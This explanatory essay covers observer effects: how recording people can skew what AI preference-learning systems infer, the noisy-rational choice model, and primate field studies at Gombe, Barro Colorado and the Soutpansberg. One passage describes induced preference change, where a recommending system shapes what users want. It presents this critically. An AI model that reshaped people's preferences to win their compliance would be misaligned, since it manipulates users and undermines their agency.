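# How AI observation of people changes the behaviour it observes

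## What observation can change, and how machines learn preferences from behaviour

An observer effect is any change an observer causes in a subject's behaviour, including one caused only by the subject's belief that someone is watching. The term is used in the study of animals and in the social sciences, but it now applies more widely because AI systems record what people type, say, buy and watch. Some of these systems use the record to work out what people want. People who know they are being recorded may act differently, and a system that treats the record as evidence of how they normally behave, or of what they want, may then learn something false. Biologists who follow wild animals have argued over a version of this problem for about ninety years.

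The American psychologist Clarence Ray Carpenter gave the classic statement of the biologist's aim in 1934. He had studied howler monkeys on Barro Colorado, an island in Panama, and feared that an observer's presence might completely distort their normal behaviour. He wanted to see their activity "as it would have occurred had there been no observer present". Crofoot, Lambert and colleagues quote the passage at the start of *Does watching a monkey change its behaviour?*, their study of capuchin monkeys on the same island.

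Carpenter was looking for baseline behaviour, meaning what the subject would do in the same situation with no observer. Nobody can watch it directly, because the subject would then have an observer. A researcher has to estimate it indirectly, for instance with a radio collar that the animal has stopped noticing, and compare the result with what people see when they are present.

### Habituation as a field technique

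Robert Yerkes, a Yale psychobiologist, prompted Carpenter to go to Panama because he wanted studies of wild primates to compare with those of captive ones. *Place, Practice and Primatology* (2005), a history of Carpenter's methods, records the founders' argument that primates could be seen among their natural companions and surroundings only in the field. Early attempts went badly. Yerkes sponsored Harold Bingham's 1929 expedition to watch gorillas in the Belgian Congo, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Carpenter, Clarence Ray*, Bingham came back with few observations, partly because gorillas are shy. Carpenter spent nearly eight months on Barro Colorado between 1931 and 1933 and managed to watch the howler monkeys for long stretches.

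Early ethologists, the biologists who study animals in their natural surroundings, often worked from hides. A hide keeps animals from noticing the observer, but it also confines the observer to one spot. Carpenter instead proposed "neutral exposure", the idea that animals will come to ignore people if they meet them often enough and nothing good or bad follows.

Field workers took the word "habituation" from the laboratory, where it refers to a form of learning in which an organism responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, as Alcayna-Stevens (2016) explains in *Habituating field scientists*. Williamson and Feistner (2011), in *Habituating primates*, use a 1963 definition, which adds the condition that no reinforcement of any kind follows the stimulus, meaning that it brings neither harm nor benefit. In fieldwork, "habituation" also refers to the work of getting animals used to observers.

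Getting wild animals used to an observer can take years. Williamson and Feistner tell observers to show themselves as often as possible, in the same clothes and in a relaxed posture, and never to hide or creep up. At first the animals usually leave, so the observer gives up data to get them used to being watched. Their reactions range from panicked flight through silent avoidance, curiosity and threat displays to disregard. Bushbabies need less than an hour and some baboons a few months, but chimpanzees and lowland gorillas that nobody has fed or hunted need five to fifteen years. At one gorilla site, three years of effort lengthened the average contact from about seven minutes to about twenty.

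Animals that no longer flee from observers may still be affected by them. Observers judge habituation complete when the conspicuous reactions of flight, alarm calls and threats stop, but an animal could drop all of these and still rest less or look up from its food more often. Crofoot and colleagues therefore ask whether habituated animals behave differently when people follow them than when no one does.

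An animal may stay near people for different reasons. Čapkun-Huot, Blumstein and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a unified framework for studying behavioural tolerance*, separate habituation, a learning process, from tolerance, a state in which the animal detects a possible threat but reacts little or not at all. Habituation can produce tolerance, but so can inheritance, early experience or food. An animal that tolerates people because they feed it has learned that people matter, which is nearly the opposite of learning to ignore them. Animals in poor condition may also take more risks near predators, so an animal can seem calm because it is in poor condition. Bejder, Samuels and colleagues (2009) thought confusion over these terms was common enough to put their "use and misuse" in the subtitle of *Impact assessment research*.

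Some critics reject the idea of a neutral observer outright. Alcayna-Stevens traces this view to the primatologist Barbara Smuts, who held that animals know better than to accept a researcher as a neutral object, and to the philosophers who followed her. Allan, Bailey and Hill (2020), in *Habituation is not neutral or equal*, make the more modest complaint that field studies rely on the assumption that observers are neutral but seldom test it. Measurements have given mixed results on whether habituated monkeys change their behaviour when people are near.

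### What changes, and which observers change it

Observation can change the behaviour a person shows, the situation they act in, or the preference behind the behaviour. For example, a woman who knows that her music app logs every song may play the embarrassing ones on an old CD player instead. This changes the behaviour the app records, but not her taste or what she listens to. If the app starts showing her list to friends, or offering concert tickets to a band's most devoted fans, her situation changes because playing the same song now brings an audience or a reward. If months of the app's suggestions lead her to love a style she used to dislike, her preference has changed. This last case is called induced preference change, in which the system observing or serving a person changes what they want, not only what they show.

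Observing animals can change both the act and the situation. Williamson and Feistner relay a colleague's report of chimpanzees that sat down and waited for slow observers to catch up, or disappeared into thickets to lose them. They also warn that leopards and other carnivores are unlikely to approach while a human is present, so the group under study may be safer than its neighbours. A neighbouring group that is not used to people may run away and leave a fruiting tree to the habituated group. A monkey that then feeds longer in that tree may be reacting to the absence of rivals, which the observer caused, rather than to the observer directly.

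Each change calls for a different remedy. If the subject merely concealed an act, a hidden observer would reveal it. If the situation has changed, hiding the observer does nothing until somebody removes the new reward or risk. Neither step undoes a change of preference, so the woman who has come to love the new style will go on playing it after she deletes the app. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticises the whole project of fitting AI to people's expressed preferences on this basis. It argues that, by that standard alone, a system that respects people's agency looks the same as one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

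In practice, the line between act and situation is blurry. An observer is itself an audience, and a person who hides a song from the log is already responding to a risk, however small. Still, we can usually ask whether anything besides the watching has changed.

An AI observer is a system that records, scores, predicts or learns from a person's behaviour, whether or not a human is also watching. Examples include workplace software that logs typing and screens, a chatbot service that keeps conversations for training, a recognition program that sorts camera footage, and a watch that turns pulse and movement into a sleep score. These systems can differ from each other, and from a biologist in a forest, in whether the subject notices them, whether the observation has consequences, who the subject thinks is behind it, and how long they stay.

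People can become self-conscious when they believe they are being observed, so even a dummy camera can change how they act. Observation they don't know about cannot affect them this way, but it can still alter their situation. For example, if a shop's website secretly tracks a visitor's browsing and reorders its goods accordingly, the visitor chooses from a different display.

Most AI observers differ from Carpenter's ideal because their observations have consequences. Čapkun-Huot and colleagues describe a population of mouflon, a wild sheep, that one of them watched on Kerguelen Island after hunting had stopped. Over three years, the sheep went from keeping more than 80 metres away from people to letting them within 30, but a few gunshots restored the original distance. Habituation in the strict sense requires neutral exposure, meaning that nothing follows from the encounter. A person who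 stops minding a record that feeds a pay review, a recommendation or a training run has therefore not habituated in this sense. "Tolerance" is the safer word because it leaves the cause open.

The identity of the observer matters even to monkeys and lemurs. Many primates recognise human faces, and Williamson and Feistner mention mongoose lemurs that grew agitated when strangers followed them. People observed by an AI often have to guess who the observer is. Their keystroke log may go to a program that nobody consults, to a manager, or to a company building a product, and they respond to whichever of these they imagine.

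Habituation takes time, and it may wear off once the encounters stop. Stored data add a problem that rarely arises in the forest. A person may forget about a camera within a week, but someone could analyse its footage years later with a better model. No one can know at the time of recording what the consequences will be, so it is hard to tell whether such an observer is neutral.

### From observed choices to inferred preferences

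Preference learning is the practice of inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or actions, so that a system can act on it. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The system collects choices, along with the options that each person could have taken.
2. Its designers assume some link between choosing an option and valuing it.
3. The system works backwards to the values that would best explain the choices. Engineers call these values the reward.

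Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for working out the goals, or reward function, that would explain an observed course of action, such as a driver's route through a city.

Very different kinds of behaviour fit the scheme. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a person who switches off a robot as having chosen between stopping it and letting it carry on. The robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. Shoes standing neatly by a door are also evidence, because someone made the effort to line them up. Jeon and colleagues say that people "leak" this sort of information without meaning to.

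The link in the second step is usually noisy-rational choice, the assumption that people choose better options more often but not always. In symbols, the probability of choosing option *a* is

P(a) ∝ exp(b × V(a)),

where V(a) is the value of the option to the person, exp is the exponential function, and b measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. To get actual probabilities, one divides each option's exponential by the sum over all the options. With b at zero the choice is random; as b grows without limit, the person always takes the best option.

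Suppose someone alone in a kitchen chooses between an apple worth 2 units to them and a pear worth 1, and b is 1. The probability that they choose the apple is e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, about 73 per cent. If b were 3, it would be about 95 per cent.

Preference learning does the same calculation in reverse, working from choices to preferences. Suppose the system is given that b is 1 but not which fruit the person prefers, and it starts with equal probabilities for two hypotheses, that the apple is worth one unit more than the pear and that the pear is worth one unit more than the apple. If the person chooses the apple once, the probability of the apple hypothesis rises to 73 per cent, and a second apple choice raises it to 88 per cent. Many training methods for chatbots use the same kind of two-option choice. A person picks the better of two answers, and thousands of these picks determine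 the reward that the model is then trained to maximise.

The calculation has known weaknesses even when nobody is watching. Choices reveal only the product of b and the difference in value, so a careful person with a mild liking for apples looks the same as a careless one with a strong liking. Flipping the sign of both b and the values also leaves every probability unchanged, so a person who prefers apples would leave the same record as one who prefers pears but tends to pick what they like less. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out such readings. The paper adds that human errors are often systematic, as when the wording of a question sways the answer, whereas the formula treats error as random scatter around the better option. Jeon and colleagues note that the system may also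 guess wrong when it has to infer which options the person had in mind.

Learning preferences from behaviour relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that AI researchers adopted this idea largely without considering alternatives. The idea has practical appeal because people are often poor at describing what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) builds on this by giving an AI agent a person's past choices as a direct guide to their preferences, but acknowledges that a limited number of choices typically cannot determine a preference.

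Observer effects threaten a more specific assumption, that behaviour under observation reveals what people want. Someone could doubt this and still accept the rest of the method, including the formula. V(a) is supposed to be the value of the option itself. If the person in the kitchen knows that a health insurer's camera is running, the apple may be worth more to them for a reason unrelated to its taste, and a system that leaves the camera out of its model will mistake that extra value for a stronger liking for apples.

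Baseline behaviour does not necessarily show the true preference. A person may eat pastries alone and apples on camera, and may sincerely want to be someone who eats apples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On that view, the choice made under observation could sometimes be the one the person would endorse. Carpenter did not face this problem because he wanted to know only what howler monkeys do, but a system that acts on a person's behalf also has to determine which of the two behaviours to follow.

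## Feeding the chimpanzees at Gombe

Jane Goodall began the first long-term field study of wild chimpanzees in July 1960, on the shore of Lake Tanganyika in what is now Gombe National Park, Tanzania. She started by walking slowly and never hiding, much as Carpenter would have advised. At first the chimpanzees fled if she came within 500 yards. After about six months, most of them would sit and look at her calmly from 100 yards, according to *Jane Goodall’s original tale of chimpanzees still astonishes today* (Goodall, 1963).

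An adult male chimpanzee that Goodall called David Greybeard came to her camp to eat palm nuts, found some bananas, took them and returned for more. Goodall told the Academy of Achievement that she then began waiting in camp instead of getting up at half past five, and that one day he took a banana from her hand. Field workers use the term "provisioning" for feeding wild animals to bring them near. Over the next few years, a permanent feeding area in the camp drew in many other chimpanzees.

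Goodall's early descriptions suggest what the bananas may have altered. For much of the year the apes moved about in groups of three to six, and the membership kept changing. She saw as many as 25 together mainly when a favourite fruit was plentiful. Males tolerated each other well. *Chimpanzees of the Gombe Stream Reserve* (Goodall, 1965) describes seven of them mating with one female with no sign of aggression among them. A feeding station provides plentiful fruit in one place all year.

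Richard Wrangham, a primatologist who worked at Gombe, reported in 1974 that chimpanzees and baboons were both more aggressive in the feeding area than when they foraged for natural foods elsewhere. He and other primatologists cite the result in a letter that the science writer John Horgan (2014) published as *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*. The feeding station also distorted what observers in camp saw, because baboons came for the bananas too, which put predator and prey side by side. In *Do Chimpanzees Hunt Cooperatively?*, Busse recalls from his time at Gombe that once researchers followed the chimpanzees into the forest, they found that the chimpanzees mainly hunted red colobus monkeys, not baboons.

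The staff later restricted the chimpanzees' access to bananas but did not stop feeding them until 2000. Meanwhile, the research moved out of camp. Observers have regularly followed single chimpanzees all day since 1974, according to Wilson in *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*. Field researchers elsewhere now usually avoid feeding the animals they study because of the competition it caused at Gombe, according to the online magazine ProSocial World.

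Giving the chimpanzees longer to get used to people could not have solved the problem, because the bananas also changed their behaviour. A chimpanzee at the station could become indifferent to people and still fight over the fruit, just as someone can forget that a fitness app is tracking them and still walk further to earn points. Rationing might not solve the problem either, since chimpanzees may compete more fiercely for each banana when there are fewer of them.

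### The argument that feeding produced the violence

In the early 1960s Goodall's team thought the chimpanzees they knew were a single community. By 1971 it was splitting, and by the end of 1972 there were two, Kasekela in the north and Kahama in the south. Between 1974 and 1978, in what Goodall called the "Four-Year War", Kasekela males raided neighbouring territory and killed half a dozen of their former companions. Duke Today (2018) reports a suggestion that bananas at the feeding station had held the chimpanzees together in a temporary truce, when they had been two communities all along or one that was already dissolving.

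Researchers at Duke and Arizona State universities re-examined Goodall's data and concluded that other factors were also involved. A large community with internal divisions can also stay together without being fed by people. According to ScienceBlog, nearly 200 chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda, where nobody fed them, lived as one group for roughly twenty years from 1995, although observers could distinguish a western and a central cluster.

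Margaret Power made a much broader case in her 1991 book *The Egalitarians*. Field workers who kept their distance and gave no food had reported open, peaceable groups that split up to forage and came together again. Reports of strict hierarchies, closed borders and killing came mostly from Gombe and Mahale, another Tanzanian site, and researchers had fed the apes at both. Power argued that restricted feeding frustrated the apes by keeping them from food they badly wanted, and that this frustration changed their whole society. She attributed male dominance, possessive mating, territorial behaviour, the hunting of monkeys and the killings to it. If she was right, much of what biologists took to be normal chimpanzee behaviour was a response to how two research teams fed the animals.

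This is a serious argument, because the before-and-after contrast at Gombe is real and Wrangham had measured extra aggression at the station. Its weak point is the contrast with other sites, because killings are rare. The data described below show an average of about one observed or inferred killing per community every four years, so anyone who watches an unfed community for a year or two will usually see none. Peaceable reports from short studies are therefore weak evidence that those apes never killed.

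Brian Ferguson, an anthropologist at Rutgers University, defends a narrower version. He accepts in *Born to Live* that chimpanzees can make war and sometimes have. He argues that human disruption best explains the known cases of intense violence, often because it increased competition for food. The disruptions he listed for Horgan (2025), in *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes*, begin with provisioning and include habitat loss, disease and deliberate killing. In *Contextualizing Violence*, Ferguson describes a surge in colobus hunting, cannibalism of infants within the community and severe assaults on females at around the same time as the attacks on Kahama. He takes this as context for the war, though a simultaneous rise in several kinds of violence doesn't identify the cause.

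### Comparing communities

Gombe alone cannot show whether feeding led to killing, because nobody knows what would have happened there without the bananas. Thirty primatologists therefore pooled their records in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014). They compared 18 chimpanzee communities, studied for a combined 426 years, and four communities of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative. They tested two hypotheses. If human impact causes killing, it should be more common where people have disturbed the apes more. If killing is an evolved tactic for getting rid of rivals, it should depend on things like the number of males and how crowded the population is.

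Researchers listed 152 killings by chimpanzees. Observers had seen 58 of them. The researchers inferred another 41 from strong evidence, such as a body with many bite wounds, and only suspected the other 53, for instance because a healthy animal had vanished. The main analysis used only the 99 observed and inferred cases.

Three variables stood for human impact:

- whether researchers had regularly fed the community;
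- the size of the protected area, on the assumption that apes in small reserves suffer more from people;
- a disturbance score from 5 to 20, which added up ratings for habitat damage, harassment, hunting, the apes' familiarity with people when the study began, and the loss of large predators.

Each site's director rated the disturbance there without knowing the other directors' ratings. The variables for the rival hypothesis were population density, the number of adult males, and whether the community belonged to the eastern or western branch of the species.

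They then fitted 16 statistical models, each with a different selection of these variables. All the models had the form

expected killings = years of study × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …),

where each x is a variable and each b says how strongly killing varies with it. A b of 0.073 for adult males, for example, means that each additional male multiplies the expected number of killings by exp(0.073), or about 1.08. Ten more males would roughly double it. The table converts the study's estimates, averaged over all 16 models, into percentages.

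| Difference between communities | Change in expected killings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more adult male | +8% | +5% to +10% |
| One more chimpanzee per km² | +12% | just above 0 to +25% |
| Western instead of eastern branch | −54% | −83% to +28% |
| History of feeding by researchers | −8% | −21% to +9% |
| One more point of disturbance | −4% | −10% to +3% |
| 100 km² more protected area | −1% | −3% to +1% |

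Only the intervals for number of males and density exclude zero. The best model contained just those two variables, and the data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as the model with the three human-impact variables. Among the individual sites, Ngogo had the highest rate of killing, although nobody had fed its chimpanzees and people had disturbed them relatively little. The researchers recorded no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site that people had altered most.

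Wilson and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on which data they included. When they left out Ngogo, which had an unusually large number of males, only density still had a clear effect. When they added suspected killings, only the number of males had a clear effect. The estimated effect of feeding also changed from negative to positive, though its interval still included zero.

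The interval for feeding in the table looks narrower than the evidence warrants, because the averaging counts feeding as having no effect in every model that omits it, and those models carry nearly all the weight. The models that include feeding give very different estimates. In the model with only the human-impact variables, fed communities had about a quarter as many killings as unfed ones. In the model with all six variables, they had between three and four times as many, though the data gave that model almost no support. All the fed chimpanzee communities also came from just two sites, Gombe and Mahale, so the effect of feeding is hard to separate from anything else peculiar to those sites. The study gives good reason to doubt that feeding explains why some communities kill more than others, but it gives a poor estimate of what feeding did at Gombe.

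### The critics and the authors' answers

Some critics rejected the approach altogether. Robert Sussman, an anthropologist at Washington University, said in The New York Times' *Lethal Violence in Chimps Occurs Naturally, Study Suggests* (2014) that he learned nothing from the statistics because the researchers had not established a lack of human interference anywhere. Taken strictly, requiring that would rule out any test, since no study site is free of people. But a comparison only needs sites that differ enough in disturbance for an effect to show.

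In Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*, Ferguson objected to the measurements. He accepted feeding as a fair variable, but noted that its impact depends on how people do it and what else there is to eat. Four of the seven fed communities, counting the bonobos, were towards the high end for killing. He thought the disturbance score mixed relevant things with irrelevant ones. A four-point scale of habitat damage cannot show whether a change helped or harmed the chimpanzees. At Budongo in Uganda, early logging had improved their food supply because the trees that grew back were more productive, whereas later logging seems only to have harmed them.

 

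His criticism is strongest on density. Wilson and colleagues treated density as a sign of natural food abundance, but people can also crowd chimpanzees together by clearing the land around a reserve or by supplying food. If so, human impact caused some of the effect credited to density. Wilson and colleagues had found no relation between density and their disturbance score, and they had independent evidence that Ngogo's forest is rich in food. But with only 18 communities, they could easily have missed a moderate relation.

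The authors replied, in a letter that Horgan published, that feeding is neither necessary nor sufficient for killing. They had evidence of lethal aggression from seven of the eight chimpanzee sites where nobody had provided food. At Gombe and Mahale, the killings continued long after feeding stopped. In Mitumba, another Gombe community, all the observed and inferred killings came after feeding ended, although the authors suspected one earlier infanticide. They added that Gombe's baboons had lived with people for almost as long as the chimpanzees and had never ganged up to kill.

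Researchers have since found every behaviour on Power's list among chimpanzees that nobody fed, so feeding cannot have created them. This answers Power, but it is a weaker answer to Ferguson, who says only that disruption makes killing more frequent or more intense. Disruption could do that without being necessary or sufficient for killing, just as smoking causes a great deal of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it. Ferguson's position has its own difficulty, because he holds that the long-term effects of human impact are often far from obvious, and with enough local history one can find some disruption before almost any killing. The paper makes a similar complaint, that his method invites cherry-picking.

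In *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are "Adaptive"*, Horgan published a second reply from Ferguson, who counted the killings of males past infancy. Nearly half of them, 15 out of 32, occurred in nine years, during the Four-Year War at Gombe and a territorial expansion at Ngogo between 2002 and 2006. In the other 417 years of observation, chimpanzees killed nine such males from other communities and eight from their own, which does not suggest that they steadily kill to reduce the number of rivals. The count weakens the evolutionary explanation, but it gives little support to the disturbance argument, since researchers had fed the apes at only one of the two sites.

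Comparing sites also cannot detect an effect that all of them share, and people followed every community in the study. Goodall's team had warned in the 1970s that when one group is used to humans and its neighbours are not, this difference alone may decide how an encounter goes. Neighbours who run from the observers may avoid an attack, or they may scatter and leave a straggler exposed. Comparing fed and unfed communities cannot show which happens more often. To find out, researchers need a record of the same animals when no one is with them, which radio collars have since provided for some monkeys.

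## Habituated monkeys measured with and without observers

Crofoot and colleagues obtained such a record from white-faced capuchins on Barro Colorado. In 2004 they fitted radio collars to seven capuchins from four neighbouring groups. Seven 40-metre towers picked up the signals and located each animal every ten minutes, whether or not an observer was present. At first the capuchins pulled at the collars and chewed the antennae, but stopped within two weeks.

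People also followed each group on foot, for three hours at a time, about six times a month. The researchers compared the radio data from these follows with data from the same hours on the nearest day when nobody followed that group. They reasoned that capuchins trying to get away from people would travel faster, stop less and be active more of the time. They also expected the capuchins to go closer to neighbouring groups if human company made them bolder towards rivals.

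| Measure | Followed | Not followed | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (metres per minute) | 6.12 | 6.33 | 0.44 |
| Time stopped | 6.7% | 8.0% | 0.28 |
| Time active | 55.6% | 57.2% | 0.75 |
| Distance to nearest collared neighbour | 730 m | 675 m | 0.13 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if observers had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. None of the four measures had a P value that low, and only stops differed in the predicted direction. A joint test of all the measures gave a P of 0.1358. In the sentence reporting this test, observers "did" significantly affect the capuchins, but this is evidently a mistake for "did not", since both the P value and the abstract contradict it.

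With only seven animals, the study could have missed a real effect. Rough 95% intervals, calculated from the published test statistics, put the speed of followed capuchins between 12 per cent slower and 6 per cent faster than that of unfollowed ones, which rules out a large effect on speed. The interval for time spent stopped runs from 3.6 percentage points lower to 1.1 points higher. At the lower end, followed capuchins would have spent only a little more than half as much time stopped as they did when unfollowed.

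The measurements were also coarse, with an average position error of 42 metres. A capuchin moving at six metres a minute covers only about 60 metres between fixes. The researchers counted an animal as stopped if its position changed by less than ten metres, so a resting capuchin could easily register as travelling. These errors were the same with and without observers, so they could hide a real effect of observers but would not create a false difference.

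The towers also could not show what an active monkey was doing. Crofoot and colleagues point out that a followed capuchin might look around more and eat less without any change in its total activity. Observers have seen similar changes in other animals long used to people. Allan and colleagues cite a study of bat-eared foxes that were more watchful early in each observation session, and another of reef fish that cleaned each other more often when a video camera replaced the divers.

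The test of boldness was also weak because all four groups were used to people. Goodall's team worried about encounters between habituated groups and unhabituated neighbours, which the study could not examine. Crofoot and colleagues say that a proper test would track both kinds of group at the same time.

### Walking up to baboons

Allan and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about chacma baboons in South Africa's Soutpansberg mountains. Researchers had habituated the group by about 2005 and had followed it three or four days a week since 2014. From October 2017 to April 2018, two observers between them walked directly up to each of 69 baboons in the group 24 times.

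The observers measured each baboon's flight initiation distance, which is how far away an approaching person is when the animal leaves. An animal that leaves may have to abandon food or break off grooming, so in theory it should stay until the danger outweighs that loss. The more threatened it feels, the greater the distance at which it should leave. The observers also recorded how close they were when the baboon turned to look at them.

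The baboons moved away every time they were approached. In 1,637 of the approaches (98.85 per cent) the animal simply walked off. In 16 it called or grimaced as it left, and in three it flinched first. No baboon gave an alarm bark or ran for the trees or cliffs, as baboons do when they meet a predator. Low-ranking baboons give way to high-ranking ones in the same calm way, so Allan and colleagues concluded that the group saw observers as something like a high-ranking social threat.

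The baboons clearly did not treat these people as predators. Their flight distances also stayed consistent after a leopard killed a member of the group, as Allan, Bailey and Hill report in *Consistency in the flight and visual orientation distances of habituated chacma baboons* (2021). But the evidence that they treated them as "high-ranking" is weaker. Under Allan and colleagues' scoring scheme, walking off calmly fits a minimal threat just as well as a social one. Only the 16 calls and grimaces favour a social threat over a minimal one, and they occurred in about one per cent of the approaches.

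Field workers do not normally walk straight at the animals they study, so the baboons' responses to a direct approach may be a poor guide to how they behave when an observer stands at a distance. Allan and colleagues reply that observers displace animals by accident throughout the day, and that the baboons responded consistently whether an approach began 2.5 or 34 metres away. This consistency is good evidence that the test measures something stable about the baboons, but it does not show what they do when the observer stands still or is absent.

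The evidence for differences between individuals is stronger. After allowing for the date and circumstances of each approach, Allan and colleagues attributed about 65 per cent of the remaining variation in flight distance to differences between individual baboons. A baboon one standard deviation shyer than average moved off at about 1.6 times the average distance, whereas open habitat lengthened the distance by only about 13 per cent. Baboons that looked round early also tended to leave early. Whether the group knew the approaching person made little difference.

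A single group can contain animals that barely mind people and others that keep well away from them, even after more than a decade of contact. Field reports often conceal this variation by describing a whole group as "fully habituated". The variation matters because observers record some animals better than others, and the ones they miss may be the shy ones.

### Who is missing from the record

Allan, White and Hill (2022), in *Intolerant baboons avoid observer proximity, creating biased inter-individual association patterns*, looked for this bias in the same group, this time without walking up to the baboons. An observer filmed one baboon for 30 seconds, then named every other baboon within 5 metres, 2.5 metres and 1 metre of it, and any that were touching it. Biologists use records like these to draw social networks, which show which animals spend time near each other. The researchers used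 3,445 such observations of 65 baboons from 2018 and 2019, and split them at 4.5 metres, the median distance between the observer and the filmed baboon.

Shy and tolerant baboons appeared as neighbours about equally often when the observer stood further away than that, but tolerant ones appeared more often than shy ones when the observer was closer. Close contact fell the most. In 2018, a baboon of average tolerance was touching the filmed animal only about half as often when the observer was near. But some tolerant animals appeared within 5 metres more often when the observer was near. Allan, White and Hill suggest that these animals may have used the person to keep less tolerant, dominant baboons at a distance.

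The observer's distance from the filmed baboon explains part of the pattern. If the observer is six metres away, a neighbour five metres from the filmed baboon can be as far as eleven metres from the observer. If the observer is two metres away, any baboon that wants to groom the filmed one has to come within about two metres of a person. Leaving shy animals out of the study doesn't solve the problem, because they still stay away from the baboons being filmed.

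The networks drawn from near and far observations were only weakly correlated (0.14 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match), and a baboon with many connections in one network did not reliably have many in the other. This result is less convincing than it looks, because each baboon had only 12 to 14 half-minute observations per distance per year. Two networks built from so little data might match poorly even if the observer always stood in the same place. One could check this by randomly splitting the observations from a single distance and comparing the two halves.

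Allan, White and Hill also do not say they chose the distances at random, so the observer may have stood closer when the baboons were already more spread out. The link with tolerance is harder to explain away, because they had measured each baboon's tolerance beforehand, and it predicted which ones went missing when the observer was near but not when the observer was farther away.

Standing further back would help, but even at five metres about a tenth of the group would still be watching the observer. The longest distance at which any baboon reacted to an approach was 16.7 metres, so Allan and colleagues estimate that an observer would have to stay more than 17 metres away to avoid such effects entirely. At that distance, it is hard to see the details that habituation is meant to let people observe.

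### Predators that stay away

An observer can also alter an animal's life without the animal reacting to the observer. In 1986, Lynne Isbell went to Amboseli in Kenya to study the social lives of 76 vervets, small African monkeys that leopards often eat. They lived in six groups that were well used to people. Isbell (1994) recalls that they usually treated the researchers like "just another species of gazelle", which is about as close to Carpenter's ideal as an observer can get. She then watched predators and other dangers nearly wipe out the population.

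According to ProSocial World's *Quantum chimpanzees*, Isbell and Truman Young reported in 1993 that vervets had disappeared 3.6 times as often when researchers were away from the site. The disappearances don't prove that the monkeys were killed. But leopards, unlike the monkeys, had not got used to humans, and the researchers saw them most often in the two days after coming back, as one would expect if leopards had moved in while the people were gone.

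This makes predation very hard to study on foot. Isbell et al. (2018) note that in ten years of work on baboons in Botswana, observers witnessed only three leopard attacks. In 26 months with vervets in southern Kenya, observers saw none and found the remains of only one animal, although there were indirect signs of leopard predation. Isbell and her colleagues instead put GPS collars on leopards, vervets and baboons and tracked them with nobody following. Isbell and Bidner (2016), in *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) alarm calls to leopards (Panthera pardus)*, describe a 14-month study that also used sound recorders and camera traps, which passing animals set off, and conclude that the vervets' alarm calls deter leopards. An observer on foot could hardly have tested this, because the leopard would probably have left before any monkey called.

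If people keep leopards away, monkeys might learn to take more risks when people are around. Biologists call this the human shield effect. It also occurs outside research. Moose give birth near roads and buildings, where brown bears are less likely to come, and mountain nyala, an Ethiopian antelope, spend the night beside villages to avoid hyenas. Nowak, le Roux and colleagues, in *Human observers impact habituated samango monkeys' perceived landscape of fear* (2014), tested whether researchers have the same effect on the monkeys they follow.

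Samango monkeys live in trees, and at the study site in the Soutpansberg they face the most danger near the ground, where leopards and caracals ambush them. Nowak and her colleagues hung plastic basins in 16 trees, eight for each of two habituated groups, at heights of 0.1, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 metres. Every morning for 20 days they buried 25 peanuts in sawdust in each basin, and in the afternoon counted how many were left. Other researchers followed the groups on some of those days for unrelated work, so the team could compare days with and without observers.

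The number of peanuts left behind indicates how safe the monkeys felt. In theory, an animal should stop searching a basin when

H = C + P + M,

where H is the rate at which it is still finding food, C is the energy it spends searching, P is the cost of the risk from predators, and M is the value of whatever else it could be doing. As the monkey eats, the remaining peanuts become harder to find and H falls. A monkey that feels safer has a lower P, so it goes on searching for longer and leaves fewer peanuts.

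On days without people, both groups left the most peanuts in the lowest basins. On days with people, they left fewer at every height, and in one group, Barn, the difference between low and high basins disappeared. If the researchers had worked only on days when somebody was following Barn, they would have concluded that its monkeys were no more afraid of the ground than of the treetops. The other group, House, still left more peanuts near the ground when people were present.

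Other explanations also fit the formula. People may have driven off rival groups, which Nowak and colleagues mention as a possible benefit of having observers around. But such a general benefit would not obviously matter more at ground level, whereas protection from leopards would. The days with people also followed the researchers' timetable rather than being chosen at random, though it is not clear why that would have changed how the monkeys fed at different heights.

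Scientific American describes a samango monkey that came to the ground for peanuts and scanned for predators, but did not look behind her once she realised Nowak was there. The monkey would pass any ordinary test of habituation, but Nowak's presence had still changed her behaviour.

Observers can also help predators. At Gombe, red colobus monkeys fled from people following habituated chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees used the panic to catch them. Craig Stanford reported this in 1998, and Nowak and colleagues cite it as the reverse of what happened at Amboseli. Whether predator or prey benefits depends on which animals are used to people. Monkeys that people hunt may regard a researcher as another predator, according to Mongabay's *Monkeys use field scientists as human shields against predators* (2014).

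The researchers who follow the Soutpansberg baboons now leave the group alone for several days in a row so that its encounters with predators stay closer to normal. Laura LaBarge, who studies fear in samango monkeys, writes for the Leakey Foundation that watching habituated primates directly has obscured some of the most basic questions about how they and their predators interact.

### How tolerance spreads and changes

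In Uganda's Budongo Forest, researchers were still habituating a chimpanzee community called Waibira when two young females moved in from the neighbouring Sonso community, where people had been a familiar sight for years. The Waibira chimpanzees then changed how they behaved towards observers, apparently because they had seen that the newcomers were not afraid. The evidence is limited, because there were only two immigrants and the researchers tested this explanation only after the event. If it is right, some chimpanzees became calm by watching others rather than through their own experience of people, which is not habituation in the strict sense.

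The reaction to people can also change form instead of fading. Researchers followed a troop of South African vervets through months five to twelve of habituation and recorded self-directed behaviour, such as scratching, which primatologists often treat as a sign of tension. This behaviour declined over the period, but from the ninth month it began to vary with the observer's position relative to the monkey. These vervets seem to have gone from being generally uneasy about people to keeping track of where a particular person was.

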